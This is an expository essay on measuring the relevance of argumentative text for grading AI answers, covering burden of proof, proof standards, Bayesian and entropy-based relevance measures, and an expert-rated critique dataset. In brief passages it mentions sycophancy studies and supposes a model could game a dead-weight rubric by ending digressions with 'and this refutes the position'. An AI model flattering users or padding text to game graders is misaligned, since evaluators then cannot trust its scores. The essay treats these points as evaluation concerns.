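| Remark | For the doubter | For the denier | For the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The other city's figures cover traffic, not deaths" | Enough to justify doubt | Weakens the consultant's case but does not support the opposite forecast | Leaves one possible benefit unproved |
| "Many drivers would switch to motorcycles" | Useful, but more than doubt requires | Evidence for the opposite forecast | A possible cost to weigh |
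| "The revenue would pay for buses" | Irrelevant without a link to deaths | Irrelevant without a link to deaths | A reason to adopt the charge |

A sentence such as "There is no evidence that the charge will save lives" may express doubt or introduce a denial. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser count it as a fallacy to present a negative standpoint as mere doubt, because the speaker then avoids the burden of proof that the standpoint carries. A grader who finds the sentence in a critique should check what the critique concludes. If it concludes that deaths will not fall, it has to support that forecast.

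When both sides have a burden of proof, one of them has to go first. *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2002) compares two conversations. In one, a speaker accuses somebody of dropping a vase and responds to the denial by demanding proof of innocence. In the other, a speaker mentions that Jan's train leaves at ten, and the listener objects that the trains run at odd hours. Both disputes are mixed, but the accuser should begin in the first and the objector in the second. A statement normally stands until someone gives a reason against it, unless it conflicts from the start with what the parties have already accepted, as accusations and proposals usually do but routine information usually does not.

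On this account the adviser should begin, because the proposal would change how the city charges its drivers. The forecast is a less clear case. It contradicts nothing that an undecided official has accepted, but a colleague who already expects no effect could ask the consultant to begin. The nineteenth-century writer Richard Whately gave existing institutions the benefit of the doubt, but van Eemeren and Houtlosser point out that people often disagree about what the status quo is.

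### How much support is enough

A burden of proof also needs a *standard of proof*, the amount of support that meets it. In a critical discussion, the antagonist judges whether an answer is thorough enough. A court cannot leave that judgment to the opposing party, and the Carneades system uses standards modelled on those of the law.

In *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, Gordon, Prakken and Walton apply a proof standard to each disputed statement separately, so a minor premise can need less support than the main claim. They define three standards. A statement meets *scintilla of evidence* if at least one defensible argument supports it. It meets *best argument* if some defensible argument for it takes priority over every defensible argument against it. It meets *dialectical validity* if at least one defensible argument supports it and no defensible argument opposes it.

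Gordon and Walton (2010), in *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens*, use four standards that follow legal practice more closely. Walton's book *Burden of Proof, Presumption and Argumentation* (2014) uses the same four. An audience gives each applicable argument a weight from 0 to 1. Let *p* be the weight of the strongest argument for the claim, and *c* the weight of the strongest argument against it, or 0 if there is none. Somebody has to choose the thresholds α, β and γ.

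| Standard | Condition |
|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one applicable argument supports the claim |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The scintilla standard holds, and *p* > *c* |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Preponderance holds, *p* > α, and *p* − *c* > β |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The clear-and-convincing standard holds, and *c* < γ |

Suppose the consultant finds crash data from a very similar city, and the audience gives this argument for T a weight of 0.7. The best argument against T, about motorcycles, gets 0.5. The forecast meets the preponderance standard. But if α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, it does not meet the clear-and-convincing standard, because the two weights differ by 0.2, which is less than β. A doubter could accept every weight and still reasonably reject the forecast under the stricter standard.

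An argument that does not lead to T has no effect on *p* or *c*, however strongly it supports some other conclusion. Ten weak arguments for T count no more than the strongest of them, because the formulas compare single arguments and do not add their weights. This removes the reward for padding, but it undervalues a case that rests on several modest, independent pieces of evidence. Walton and Macagno mention that a later version of Carneades models cumulative arguments.

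Carneades also qualifies the rule that a doubter doesn't have to prove anything. Gordon and colleagues distinguish between ordinary premises, which the arguer has to support; assumptions, which stand until somebody questions them; and exceptions, which defeat an argument only if the critic supports them. In the consultant's argument, "traffic fell in the other city" would be an ordinary premise and "the two cities are alike" an assumption. The doubter can challenge either just by questioning it. But a doubter who suggests that a bridge closure caused the fall is raising an exception, and has to provide evidence of the closure.

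Scholars disagree about whether legal ideas of proof suit ordinary argument. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) argues that the comparison holds because the two settings share an underlying structure. Even if it does, the official's question doesn't specify a standard of proof. "More likely than not" would be sensible for planning, but an official who intended to cut the ambulance budget because they expected fewer crashes should require stronger proof.

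### Asking where an argument is going

A reader who reaches paragraph C can ask how the remark about buses is relevant. Walton and Macagno hold that this question shifts an evidential burden to the arguer, who must then give some indication of why it is. If the arguer gives no answer, the default assumption is that the remark is irrelevant. The burden is light. In their courtroom example, the prosecutor had to outline how the testimony connected to the robbery, but did not have to prove at that point that the defendant was guilty.

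Van Eemeren and Houtlosser seem to place the burden on the critic instead, because they require anyone who alleges a fallacy to substantiate the charge. The two positions are compatible if asking a question differs from making an accusation. A critic who asks "Where is this going?" is expressing a doubt, while one who says "That is irrelevant" is advancing a standpoint. Walton and Macagno read the Acting Speaker's remark about tuna as a question that asked for a connection without yet denying that one existed. The critic can therefore start by asking such a question, without having to prove that there is no connection.

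An evaluator could get a reply only by putting the question to the model in another turn, and would then be grading a different text from the finished one. The evaluator would also need to check whether the link the model supplied had any support.

The alternative is to grade the text as it stands, and to count a passage as irrelevant when neither the text nor common knowledge connects it to the issue. Graders need to apply this default with restraint, because requiring writers to state every link would penalise sensible omissions and reward long-windedness.

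### Strategic manoeuvring

People who argue usually want both to be reasonable and to win. Van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser call the attempt to do both *strategic manoeuvring*. It involves choosing convenient material, adapting it to the audience and presenting it effectively. This is legitimate unless the arguer breaks a rule of discussion to win, in which case the manoeuvring has "derailed". Van Eemeren thinks derailments often escape notice because they closely resemble legitimate moves of the same kind.

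The consultant might lighten the burden of proof by narrowing the forecast. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser allow a party to limit a standpoint clearly at the outset, so the consultant may forecast fewer deaths inside the charging zone and decline to defend any claim about the suburbs. This is fair when the participants choose their own topic. But the official asked about the whole city, so the narrower forecast, though honest, leaves part of the question unanswered.

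Weakening the standpoint without saying so would be fallacious. An answer might open by asserting that the charge "will reduce road deaths" and conclude that it "could contribute to safer streets". The evidence may support only the second claim, and after three thousand words the reader may not remember that the first was stronger. A grader can check for this by comparing the first and last statements of the standpoint.

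The consultant could also answer objections that nobody holds, or answer only the easy part of a serious one. The critic could exaggerate the forecast to make it harder to defend, or repeat questions the consultant has already answered satisfactorily. At the concluding stage, the consultant may claim to have shown that the forecast is true when it has only survived this critic's objections. The critic may claim that the forecast is false because the consultant failed to defend it, a fallacy called the argument from ignorance.

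Van Eemeren and Houtlosser accept that treating an unproved claim as false can be justified when a decision cannot be delayed. A council that has to vote on Friday may reasonably leave the hoped-for fall in deaths out of its calculations, even though it has no evidence that deaths will stay the same.

### Agreement and truth

A critical discussion succeeds when the parties agree, but some philosophers think agreement is the wrong goal. Lumer (2006) argues in *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation* that sharing a claim does not make it true. Disagreement matters because at least one party must be wrong, and false beliefs lead to bad decisions. In a caricature Lumer takes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, if agreement were all that mattered, the best method might be to hire a mediator who secretly finds out which party gives way more easily and works on that one. The pragma-dialectical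 rules include no such tricks, and they require reasons and sound inferences. Lumer considers this inconsistent because these requirements serve truth, which the official goal does not mention. He recommends *justified consensus*, in which the parties share a conclusion and, ideally, good grounds for it.

The philosophers John Biro and Harvey Siegel illustrate the problem with two voters who believe that the most handsome candidate should win. The voters discuss who is the most handsome, follow all the discussion rules and agree on candidate C. Garssen and van Laar (2010), in *A Pragma-Dialectical Response to Objectivist Epistemic Challenges*, concede that the pragma-dialectical model permits this. They reply that people need argument most when they have no agreed criteria for truth, and ask who is to decide which contested beliefs are justified. They leave starting points to the parties,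 and methods for assessing premises to the academic disciplines. The parties have less freedom over patterns of inference, which must help them find errors. If they agree to use a pattern that doesn't help them find errors, they reach at most a "pseudo-resolution".

This is a fair defence of a theory of discussion, but it does little to help an official who has to rely on the outcome. Two copies of the same language model might both accept that lighter traffic always means fewer deaths. They could then agree on T within a few turns, giving only relevant reasons. Neither could challenge the shared premise, because the rules do not let the parties reopen an agreed starting point during the discussion. The official, who never accepted that premise, would receive a confident but poorly supported forecast. An evaluator can still use the relevance rule to check whether each reason bears on T, but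 should choose the starting points based on the evidence rather than on what the debaters agree on.

### What to write down before grading

*Delivering The Goods In Critical Discussion* (1998) describes the overview that an analyst should draw up, which covers the difference of opinion, the parties' positions, their shared premises, their arguments and criticisms, and the conclusion they reach. An evaluator of relevance also needs to fix the burden and the standard of proof. For the official's question, the notes might read as follows:

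- *Issue*: whether the proposed charge will reduce road deaths in this city within three years.
- *Standpoint*: whether the text asserts this, denies it or only doubts it. A recommendation to adopt the charge is a different standpoint.
- *Burden*: a text that answers yes or no must support its answer. A critique that only expresses doubt has to identify a gap in the case.
- *Order*: if two texts take opposite sides, the one that asserts the reduction goes first.
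- *Standard*: more likely than not.
- *Starting points*: the city's crash records and the published terms of the charge. "Less traffic means fewer deaths" needs an argument.
- *Critical questions*: whether speeds will rise, whether drivers will switch to motorcycles, whether evidence from elsewhere applies here, and whether the effect will come in time. The evaluator has to supply these because a written answer has no antagonist to ask them.
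- *Default*: a passage with no stated or obvious link to the issue counts as irrelevant.

Before reading the text, the evaluator can settle everything except the standpoint, which has to come from the text unless the prompt assigned one. If the text never takes a standpoint on the issue, the evaluator should record that.

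## Relevance as a change in the probability of an answer

An evaluator who has written down the issue and the burden of proof still has to judge how relevant each passage is to the issue. Two research traditions help turn that judgement into a number. Bayesian psychologists compare how probable a claim is with and without a premise. Linguists who study conversation list the possible answers to a question and check which ones a statement rules out. More recent work combines the two approaches by measuring how a statement changes the probabilities of the listed answers.

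### The likelihood ratio

In the Bayesian tradition, a probability expresses how strongly a particular person believes something. A premise X is relevant to a hypothesis H for that person if learning X would change the probability they assign to H, so that P(H | X) differs from P(H).

The rule for updating is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false:

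odds of H after learning X = odds of H before × P(X given H) / P(X given not-H)

The fraction at the end, the *likelihood ratio*, compares how probable the premise X would be if H were true with how probable it would be if H were false. X supports H if the ratio is above 1, counts against H if it is below 1, and is irrelevant to H if it is exactly 1.

*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) uses this framework to distinguish how convinced a person is after hearing an argument from how much the argument changed their belief. "God exists, because God exists" is deductively valid, and a believer will be fully convinced of its conclusion. But it changes nobody's belief, so Hahn and Oaksford count it as a maximally poor argument.

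The ratio measures change better than the difference between two probabilities does. Moving from 0.50 to 0.75 and moving from 0.75 to certainty are both differences of 0.25, but the first triples the odds and the second makes them infinite. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014) makes the same objection to using the difference.

The ratio also shows when a lack of evidence is relevant. Hahn and Oaksford compare "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" with the claim that a drug is safe because tests found no toxic effects. The second argument can be good, because a proper test would probably have detected toxicity. Suppose an official gives a probability of 0.40 to T, the claim that the congestion charge will reduce road deaths in the city within three years, and then learns that a trial of the charge found no reduction. If the trial had an 80% chance of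 detecting a real effect and a 10% chance of reporting a false one, the ratio is 0.20/0.90, and the probability of T falls to 0.13. If the trial had only a 15% chance of detecting a real effect, the probability falls only to 0.39.

### The congestion-charge answer in numbers

The table below gives scores for the constructed answer. All figures are invented. The official initially assigns a probability of 0.40 to T and 0.50 to the claim that the city should adopt the charge, and believes that any new buses would take four years to arrive. Each row starts again from these beliefs.

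| Paragraph | Probability of the premise if T is true | Probability of the premise if T is false | Ratio for T | New probability of T | Ratio for adoption | New probability for adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: road deaths are a grave harm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B: traffic fell after another city's charge | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| C: revenue would pay for buses | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.67 |
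| D: car dealers fund the opponents | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.1 | 0.52 |

The initial odds of T are 0.40/0.60, or two to three. Paragraph B multiplies them by 1.5, which gives even odds, a probability of 0.50. Paragraph C does not change the forecast, because the buses would arrive too late, but it changes the recommendation the most. Paragraph A changes neither belief, because the official already accepts it.

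If the premises are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, we can multiply their ratios. The four paragraphs together then raise the probability that the city should adopt the charge from 0.50 to 0.77. They raise the probability of T only from 0.40 to 0.50, and all of that increase comes from B.

D would matter if the answer had reported what the opponents say about deaths. Hahn, Harris and Corner point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that a Bayesian account can include the reliability of a source. Suppose independent researchers would say "deaths will not fall" with probability 0.8 if that were true and 0.4 if it were false. Hearing this from them would reduce the probability of T to 0.25. A campaign funded by car dealers might say it with probability 0.9 in either case, which would leave the probability of T at 0.40. Learning who paid for it would therefore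 stop the official from giving the campaign's forecast too much weight.

### Relevance and the burden of proof

Meeting a standard of proof depends on the final probability, while relevance depends on the change in probability. Paragraph B is relevant, but it leaves T at exactly 0.50, just short of "more likely than not". An official who started at 0.90 would consider that standard met even after reading an answer with no relevant content. An evaluator therefore needs to record both the final probability and the change.

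If a doubter fully undermines paragraph B, its ratio returns to 1 and the probability of T returns to 0.40. To lower the probability further, a denier needs evidence with a ratio below 1.

Hahn and Oaksford argue that theorists have overextended the burden of proof by treating acceptance as all or nothing. A court needs a threshold because it has to reach a verdict, but people in a discussion may only want to adjust their confidence. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* defends the comparison with law against their doubts. Even the legal threshold is disputed, since Cheng (2013) argues in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* that the preponderance standard is better understood as a ratio of probabilities than as a fixed threshold of 0.5. A threshold is useful for the official, who also has to make a decision, but it is a poor test of whether a single paragraph is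 relevant.

### The question under discussion

In linguistics, the *question under discussion* is the question that participants in a conversation are currently trying to answer. Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, represents a question by its possible answers. If Mary could have invited only Alice and Grace, "Who did Mary invite?" has four complete answers: both, only Alice, only Grace, or neither. "Mary didn't invite Grace" is a *partial answer* because it rules out two of the four. For Roberts, an assertion is relevant if it at least partially answers the question under discussion, alone or combined with what the participants already accept.

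This definition is too strict for evidence. A yes-or-no question has only two answers, so a statement that rules one out settles the question. *Testing Bayesian measures of relevance in discourse* (Warstadt and Agha, 2022) gives the example "Is it going to rain?", to which "It's cloudy" is an obviously relevant reply that rules out neither answer. Paragraph B would also fail, as would excellent crash data from a similar city. B would pass only if the official already accepted that the two cities are alike and that less traffic always means fewer deaths.

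Roberts's account of *strategies* is more useful for long texts. People often approach a hard question through easier subquestions, and a subquestion belongs to the strategy if a complete answer to it would at least partly answer the main question. Someone who wants to know what seafood John will eat may sensibly ask whether John is allergic to clams. In an answer about the congestion charge, "Will traffic fall?" and "Will speeds rise?" could belong to a strategy for T, though each would need other information as well. "Where will the revenue go?" could not belong to it if the buses will arrive too late. A grader can therefore identify the subquestion that each section of a long answer addresses, then check whether those subquestions help answer the main one.

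### Measuring the drop in uncertainty

Warstadt and Agha combine the two traditions by giving each possible answer a probability and measuring how a reply changes those probabilities. One of their measures uses *entropy*, the amount of uncertainty about which answer is true:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p, summed over the possible answers

A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 0.10. *Entropy reduction* is the entropy before a reply minus the entropy after it.

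Entropy reduction gives strange results when a reply upsets expectations. In one of their examples, a horse called Admiral has an 80% chance of winning until a rival takes a large lead, which cuts the chance to 20%. The news is plainly relevant, but the entropy reduction is zero because the listener is as uncertain as before. Paragraph B, the only relevant paragraph, raises the probability of T from 0.40 to 0.50. This increases the entropy slightly, so the paragraph scores −0.03 bits.

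Their other measure, *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones:

divergence = Σ p(after) × log₂ [p(after) / p(before)]

The divergence is zero only when no answer's probability has changed. Paragraph B has a small divergence of 0.03 bits. Warstadt and Agha convert the divergence to a scale from 0 to 1, on which the news about Admiral scores 0.94.

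Warstadt and Agha tested both measures on 150 short dialogues, each with a context, a yes-or-no question and a reply. Different participants estimated the probability of "yes" before the reply, estimated it after the reply, or rated how helpful the reply was. The researchers dropped 32 dialogues on which participants disagreed widely, then checked how closely the ranking of the rest by each measure correlated with their ranking by helpfulness, where 1 is a perfect match.

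| Measure | Rank correlation with rated helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" after the reply | 0.57 |
| Probability after minus probability before | 0.54 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.37 |
| Entropy reduction | 0.34 |

The final probability, the simplest measure, did best, partly because the replies in this design favoured either "yes" or neither answer, so a high final probability often went with a good reply. It is a poor general measure of relevance. When participants already thought that Ethan had probably received a cookbook from Tony, they rated the helpfulness of "Ethan's sister gave him fuzzy socks" at zero, although the probability of a cookbook was still 0.72 afterwards.

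Other replies were helpful without changing the probabilities much. A burglar wants to know whether anyone is at home, and an accomplice replies, "If there are two cars in the driveway, then someone is home." The probability rose only from 0.30 to 0.44, but participants rated the reply 0.89 for helpfulness because the burglar then knew what to check next. In a finished text, such a sentence is useful only if the text goes on to report what is in the driveway or the reader can go and look.

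### Where the numbers can mislead

A paragraph's score depends on the reader's background beliefs. If the official learned that the buses could arrive within a year, paragraph C might have a ratio of 1.1 instead of 1, and T would rise to 0.42. An official who thought that emptier roads mainly encourage speeding might swap the two probabilities for B, which would reduce its ratio to 0.67 and T to 0.31.

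Hahn and Oaksford see some dependence on the audience as a strength. Two people with different starting probabilities can still agree on the ratio. An official who began at 0.10 would move only to 0.14 after reading B, but the ratio would still be 1.5. If the two officials disagree about the ratio itself, they disagree about the evidence, and the evaluator can ask them why.

The score also depends on the list of possible answers. Suppose the official gives probabilities of 0.40 to a fall in deaths, 0.30 to no change and 0.30 to a rise, then learns that the city would suspend the charge as soon as deaths began to rise. The probabilities might become 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. This premise scores 0.21 bits on the three-answer list and zero on a list of "fall" and "no fall". The evaluator has to choose the list before scoring, and the official's question requires only two answers. The list can also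 affect the starting probabilities. Someone who knows nothing and treats all listed answers as equally likely would give T a starting probability of 0.50 with two answers and 0.33 with three. Hahn and Oaksford discuss a similar puzzle about coloured balls in an urn, and reply that enough evidence will outweigh the starting probabilities. A single long answer may not supply that much evidence.

A premise that the reader already knows doesn't change the probability they assign to an answer, however important it is to the argument. If the official already knows the other city's traffic figures, the evaluator should estimate the ratio for someone with the same background who hasn't yet learned them.

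Relevant steps can also cancel each other out. One sentence might show that drivers will give up their cars, with a ratio of 1.5, and the next might show that many will switch to motorcycles, with a ratio of 0.67. T rises from 0.40 to 0.50, then falls back to 0.40. A score for the whole passage would be zero, although both sentences bear on the question. Scoring each sentence in turn and ignoring the direction of the change would avoid this.

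Scoring premises separately fails, however, when they matter only together, as in conditional relevance. Suppose the charge might apply in either the morning or the evening, and most road deaths might happen at either time, with all four combinations equally likely. The probability of T is 0.60 if the times match and 0.20 if they don't, so it is 0.40 overall. Learning only that the charge applies in the morning, or only that most deaths happen in the morning, leaves the probability at 0.40. Learning both raises it to 0.60. The separate scores add up to zero, although the two premises together raise the probability by 0.20.

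Suppose two premises together raise the probability of an answer by 0.20, but neither has any effect alone. Measuring the change as each premise is read gives all the credit to whichever comes second. Deleting each premise separately from the full text, a comparison similar to the one behind ratings of centrality, credits each with 0.20 and so counts the same gain twice. If a text makes the same point twice, deleting either copy changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Averaging a premise's effect over every possible order divides the credit more fairly, but ten paragraphs have more than 3.6 million orders, so an evaluator would have to sample them.

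Some critics, including Walton, object that people rarely have numbers this exact. Hahn and Oaksford reply that a coarse scale of five probabilities may be enough, and that an evaluator can test whether changing the numbers changes the verdict. If B's ratio were anywhere between 1.2 and 2, the probability of T would be between 0.44 and 0.57. That range is too wide to show whether the forecast meets the standard of proof, but B is relevant at any of these ratios.

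### Getting the probabilities from a language model

A language model could supply these estimates much faster than a panel of readers. *BASIL* (2025) presents a method for studying sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. The method prompts a model for the probability of a claim before and after it is given some evidence, and for the probability of the evidence if the claim were true and if it were false. The last two probabilities are enough to calculate a likelihood ratio.

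Recent evidence on the reliability of such answers is mixed. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares a single stated probability with a belief inferred from many of a model's responses. For the best models, the stated probability recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but it did much worse for weak models. Reading uncertainty directly from the probabilities a model assigns to words is riskier. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that the entropy of the raw probabilities was almost uncorrelated with the correct entropy. Calibration raised the correlation to 0.74, but the order of the evidence still affected the results.

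Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) test irrelevance most directly in *From Evidence to Belief*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with no evidence, helpful evidence or evidence taken from a different question. Irrelevant evidence should not have changed the models' confidence, but on a set of science questions it reduced GPT-3.5's average confidence from 0.85 to 0.71 and GPT-4o's from 0.93 to 0.86. A grader using these models might therefore mistake a digression for evidence against the claim. Text from the same field affected the models more than text from an entirely different field, which matters because digressions in a long answer usually stay on topic. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. An evaluator could check by inserting an on-topic passage known to be irrelevant and seeing whether the probability of the answer changes.

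A model can become more certain without getting closer to the truth. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) tracked the fall in entropy over the possible answers and the change in the probability of the correct answer as sixteen models worked through maths and science questions. In models that had only basic training, the two did not reliably go together. Further training generally strengthened the link, though it could weaken on questions that were too hard for the model. An evaluator can judge relevance without knowing the correct answer, since misleading evidence can be relevant, but a fall in a model judge's uncertainty doesn't show that an argument is good.

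Other researchers have applied similar measures to different kinds of text. *GuessingGame* (2025) scores questions in a guessing game by how much the replies change a model's beliefs, and *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) rewards a recommendation system for conversational turns that reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) analyses a 327-word debate, but its scores describe the strength of arguments, not the change in an answer's probability. No published study appears to have measured how each passage of a long argument changes the probability of the answer at issue.

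Anyone who tries it will face an extreme form of the problem of the well-informed reader. A model whose training data included the other city's traffic figures may give T the same probability before and after reading paragraph B. Asking the model for the two likelihoods, as *BASIL* does, may help, but the model would have to estimate how surprising the figures would be to someone who had never seen them.

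## Expert ratings of critiques and the difficulty of rating relevance

Readers who know a subject can estimate how much an objection matters without working out a likelihood ratio for every sentence. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected such estimates in the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset, described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. Each item pairs a *position*, a text that makes a claim or argument, with a *critique*, a text meant to refute it. Experts score the critique on seven scales, two of which concern relevance.

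The dataset is meant to test how well language models reason about what Cooper and colleagues call conceptual questions. Nobody can look up the answers to these questions, and there is no agreed method for finding them, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Most philosophical questions are of this kind. The project assumes that people can judge the arguments on such questions more reliably than they can judge the answers.

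Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about the greatest total welfare. Bob could object that the theory conflicts with common intuitions about when it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several, or that it breaks down when amounts of welfare are infinite. Alice and Bob may never agree about utilitarianism, but they can still agree that the objection from intuition is more central, the objection from infinity is harder to dispute, and the objection from infinity hardly matters if Alice proposed the theory only for finite cases.

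### Where the critiques and ratings came from

The 2025 paper describes 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. The positions include 168 from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. The rest came from philosophy coursework, other datasets, language models and the researchers themselves. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics.

Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the researchers generated a large number, had their best model judges rate them all, and picked critiques on which the judges disagreed. They added some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. Selecting critiques this way makes the test harder for models, but it also means the share of irrelevant critiques in the dataset does not show how often models write them.

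The raters spent about 5 to 15 minutes on a short pair. Except in some early ratings, they did not see a critique's source, but they could often tell when a language model had written it. Style is a useful clue to quality in this dataset, because the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the researchers' long critiques are almost always strong. A model judge could therefore do fairly well by recognising who or what wrote each critique.

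Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and five other people supplied the remaining 512 of the 1,458 ratings. A model's score on the dataset therefore largely measures its agreement with one person, so the checks against other raters are important.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) describes a later, larger version with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. The agreement figures and error rates below come from the 2025 paper unless the text says otherwise.

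### The seven scales

Every scale runs from 0 to 1.

| Scale | Meaning of a score of 1 |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Everything in the critique is true |
| Clarity | A careful reader can work out exactly what the critique means |
| Dead weight | Nothing in the critique argues, clarifies or helps to show whether the position is correct |
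| Single issue | The critique makes only one independent point |
| Overall | The critique refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality |

For the overall score, raters start from centrality multiplied by strength. They then adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and extraneous material.

Three raters judged two critiques of the same position equally relevant, but thought only one of them worked. The position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The first critique is that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". All three raters gave it a centrality of 1, because a hidden "ought" in the premises would ruin the argument. But two of them gave it a strength of 0 and the third gave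 it 0.1, since a report of what somebody believes is descriptive even when the belief is moral. The second critique is that the hidden "ought" is in the claim that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and all three raters gave it full marks for both centrality and strength.

### Centrality as a proportion

A centrality of *p* means that refuting the attacked claims would refute a proportion *p* of the position. If the position is a single statement, a reader who had fully believed it would then give it a probability of 1 − *p*. If the position is an argument, its effect on the reader's belief would shrink by the proportion *p*. Centrality therefore measures relevance in terms of probability, assuming the attack succeeds. Strength measures how far the attack does succeed.

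The rubric, the written instructions for raters, illustrates centrality with a numerical example. A position holds that X or Y implies Z, and that X and Y each independently have a 50% chance of being true. The probability of Z is therefore 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75%. A critique argues that X is false. If the critique is right, only Y can still establish Z, and the probability of Z drops to 50%. The critique removes 25 of the original 75 percentage points, so its centrality is about 1/3.

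Multiplying by strength gives the effect of a critique that only partly succeeds. Suppose the critique halves the probability of X, from 50% to 25%, which is a strength of 0.5. The probability of Z then falls from 75% to 1 − (0.75 × 0.5), or 62.5%. This is a fall of one sixth, which equals 1/3 × 0.5.

The centrality of an attack on X depends on what else supports Z. If Y is stated as certain and X is only a hedge, the centrality is close to 0. A critique that attacks both X and Y has a centrality of 1, because nothing else supports Z.

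In another example, the position is that an AI can remember everything and that this ability makes AI agents potentially very dangerous. The critique is that "remembering everything doesn't necessarily make an agent dangerous", supported by a description of an agent that remembers a great deal and is fairly harmless. If the description is convincing, the critique has fairly high strength, because it refutes the claim that perfect memory always leads to danger. But the position is only that perfect memory can lead to danger, and one harmless agent barely affects that claim. The critique therefore has very low centrality and is, in the terms of pragma-dialectics, a straw man.

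Raters also have to read positions fairly literally. If a position is only that the single transferable vote (STV) resists tactical voting better than first-past-the-post, the reply that STV elects more extreme candidates has a centrality of 0, even though most people who take that position probably prefer STV.

If a position has several plausible readings, raters give the most weight to the one against which the critique does worst. This stops critics from picking the reading that is easiest to attack, but it can penalise a critic who made a reasonable guess about what an unclear text meant.

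Centrality is the same whether the critic says that X is false or only that X may not be true, but a critic who only expresses doubt will usually lose marks on strength. The complaint that a position "does not justify its claims" generally scores 0. Naming one unjustified claim scores little higher, unless the claim is obviously suspect. These instructions require more of the critic than the discussion rules of van Eemeren and Grootendorst, under which a doubter can simply ask for reasons. The stricter standard makes sense for a written critique, since otherwise a model could use the same complaint against any position.

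### Misdirected points and filler

*Dead weight* is the share of a critique that does not argue, clarify, or inform the reader about whether the position is correct. Wordiness does not count. Fallacies and appeals to authority do not count either, because they are at least attempts to argue. Saying that a position "doesn't engage with the nuanced complexities of the issue" is dead weight unless the critic names a complexity and explains why it matters. Complaints about emotional language are usually dead weight too, unless they support a substantive point, such as that the language replaces an argument.

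Raters use two main tests to tell filler from a misdirected argument. They consider whether a reasonable person could take the point for an attack on the position, perhaps after misreading it, and whether the critic seems to think it is one, as when the critic adds "and this refutes the position". A misdirected argument gets a low centrality rating but does not count as dead weight.

The table below applies these tests to four sentences from an invented critique. The position being critiqued is the forecast that the congestion charge will reduce road deaths.

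| Sentence in the critique | Centrality of the point | Dead weight? |
|---|---|---|
| "Emptier roads let drivers go faster, and faster crashes kill more people" | High | No |
| "The charge will never put an end to road deaths" | Very low, since the forecast is only of a reduction | No, because a careless reader could take it for a refutation |
| "The forecast overlooks the complex realities of urban life" | None, since it attacks no identifiable claim | Yes |
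| "The real scandal is the price of bus tickets" | None | Yes |

Distinguishing misreadings from filler helps anyone who wants to improve a model's writing, because a model that misreads positions needs to identify the claim at issue more carefully, while a model that produces filler mostly needs to delete it. But the test results depend partly on presentation. A rater may accept an irrelevant point as an intended attack when it is the only point in a critique, but count the same point as dead weight at the end of a longer one. A model could also lower its dead weight count by ending every digression with "and this refutes the position".

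Centrality and dead weight, even together, do not measure the share of a critique that misses the issue. Adding peripheral attacks to a central one does not lower centrality, and sincere attacks do not count as dead weight. A critique with one central objection and nine misdirected ones could therefore have a centrality of 1 and a dead weight of 0. Its low single-issue score would hint at the problem, but a critique with ten excellent objections would also score low on that measure.

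### Central but weak, or peripheral but strong

The raters often could not separate centrality from strength. Cooper and colleagues report that in very many pairs, the same critique could be read as a weak attack on something central or a strong attack on something peripheral. The reading depended on what the rater thought the critic was trying to establish, which critics rarely state exactly.

Their example concerns approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. Consider the critique that approval voting is bad because it fails a certain, extremely important criterion. Suppose approval voting does fail the criterion, but the criterion is not important. If a rater takes the critique's point to be that approval voting fails an important criterion, the critique is central but weak, and the rater might give it a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1. If the rater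 takes the point to be only that approval voting fails this criterion, the critique is completely successful but minor, and the scores might be 0.1 and 1. The product is 0.1 in both cases.

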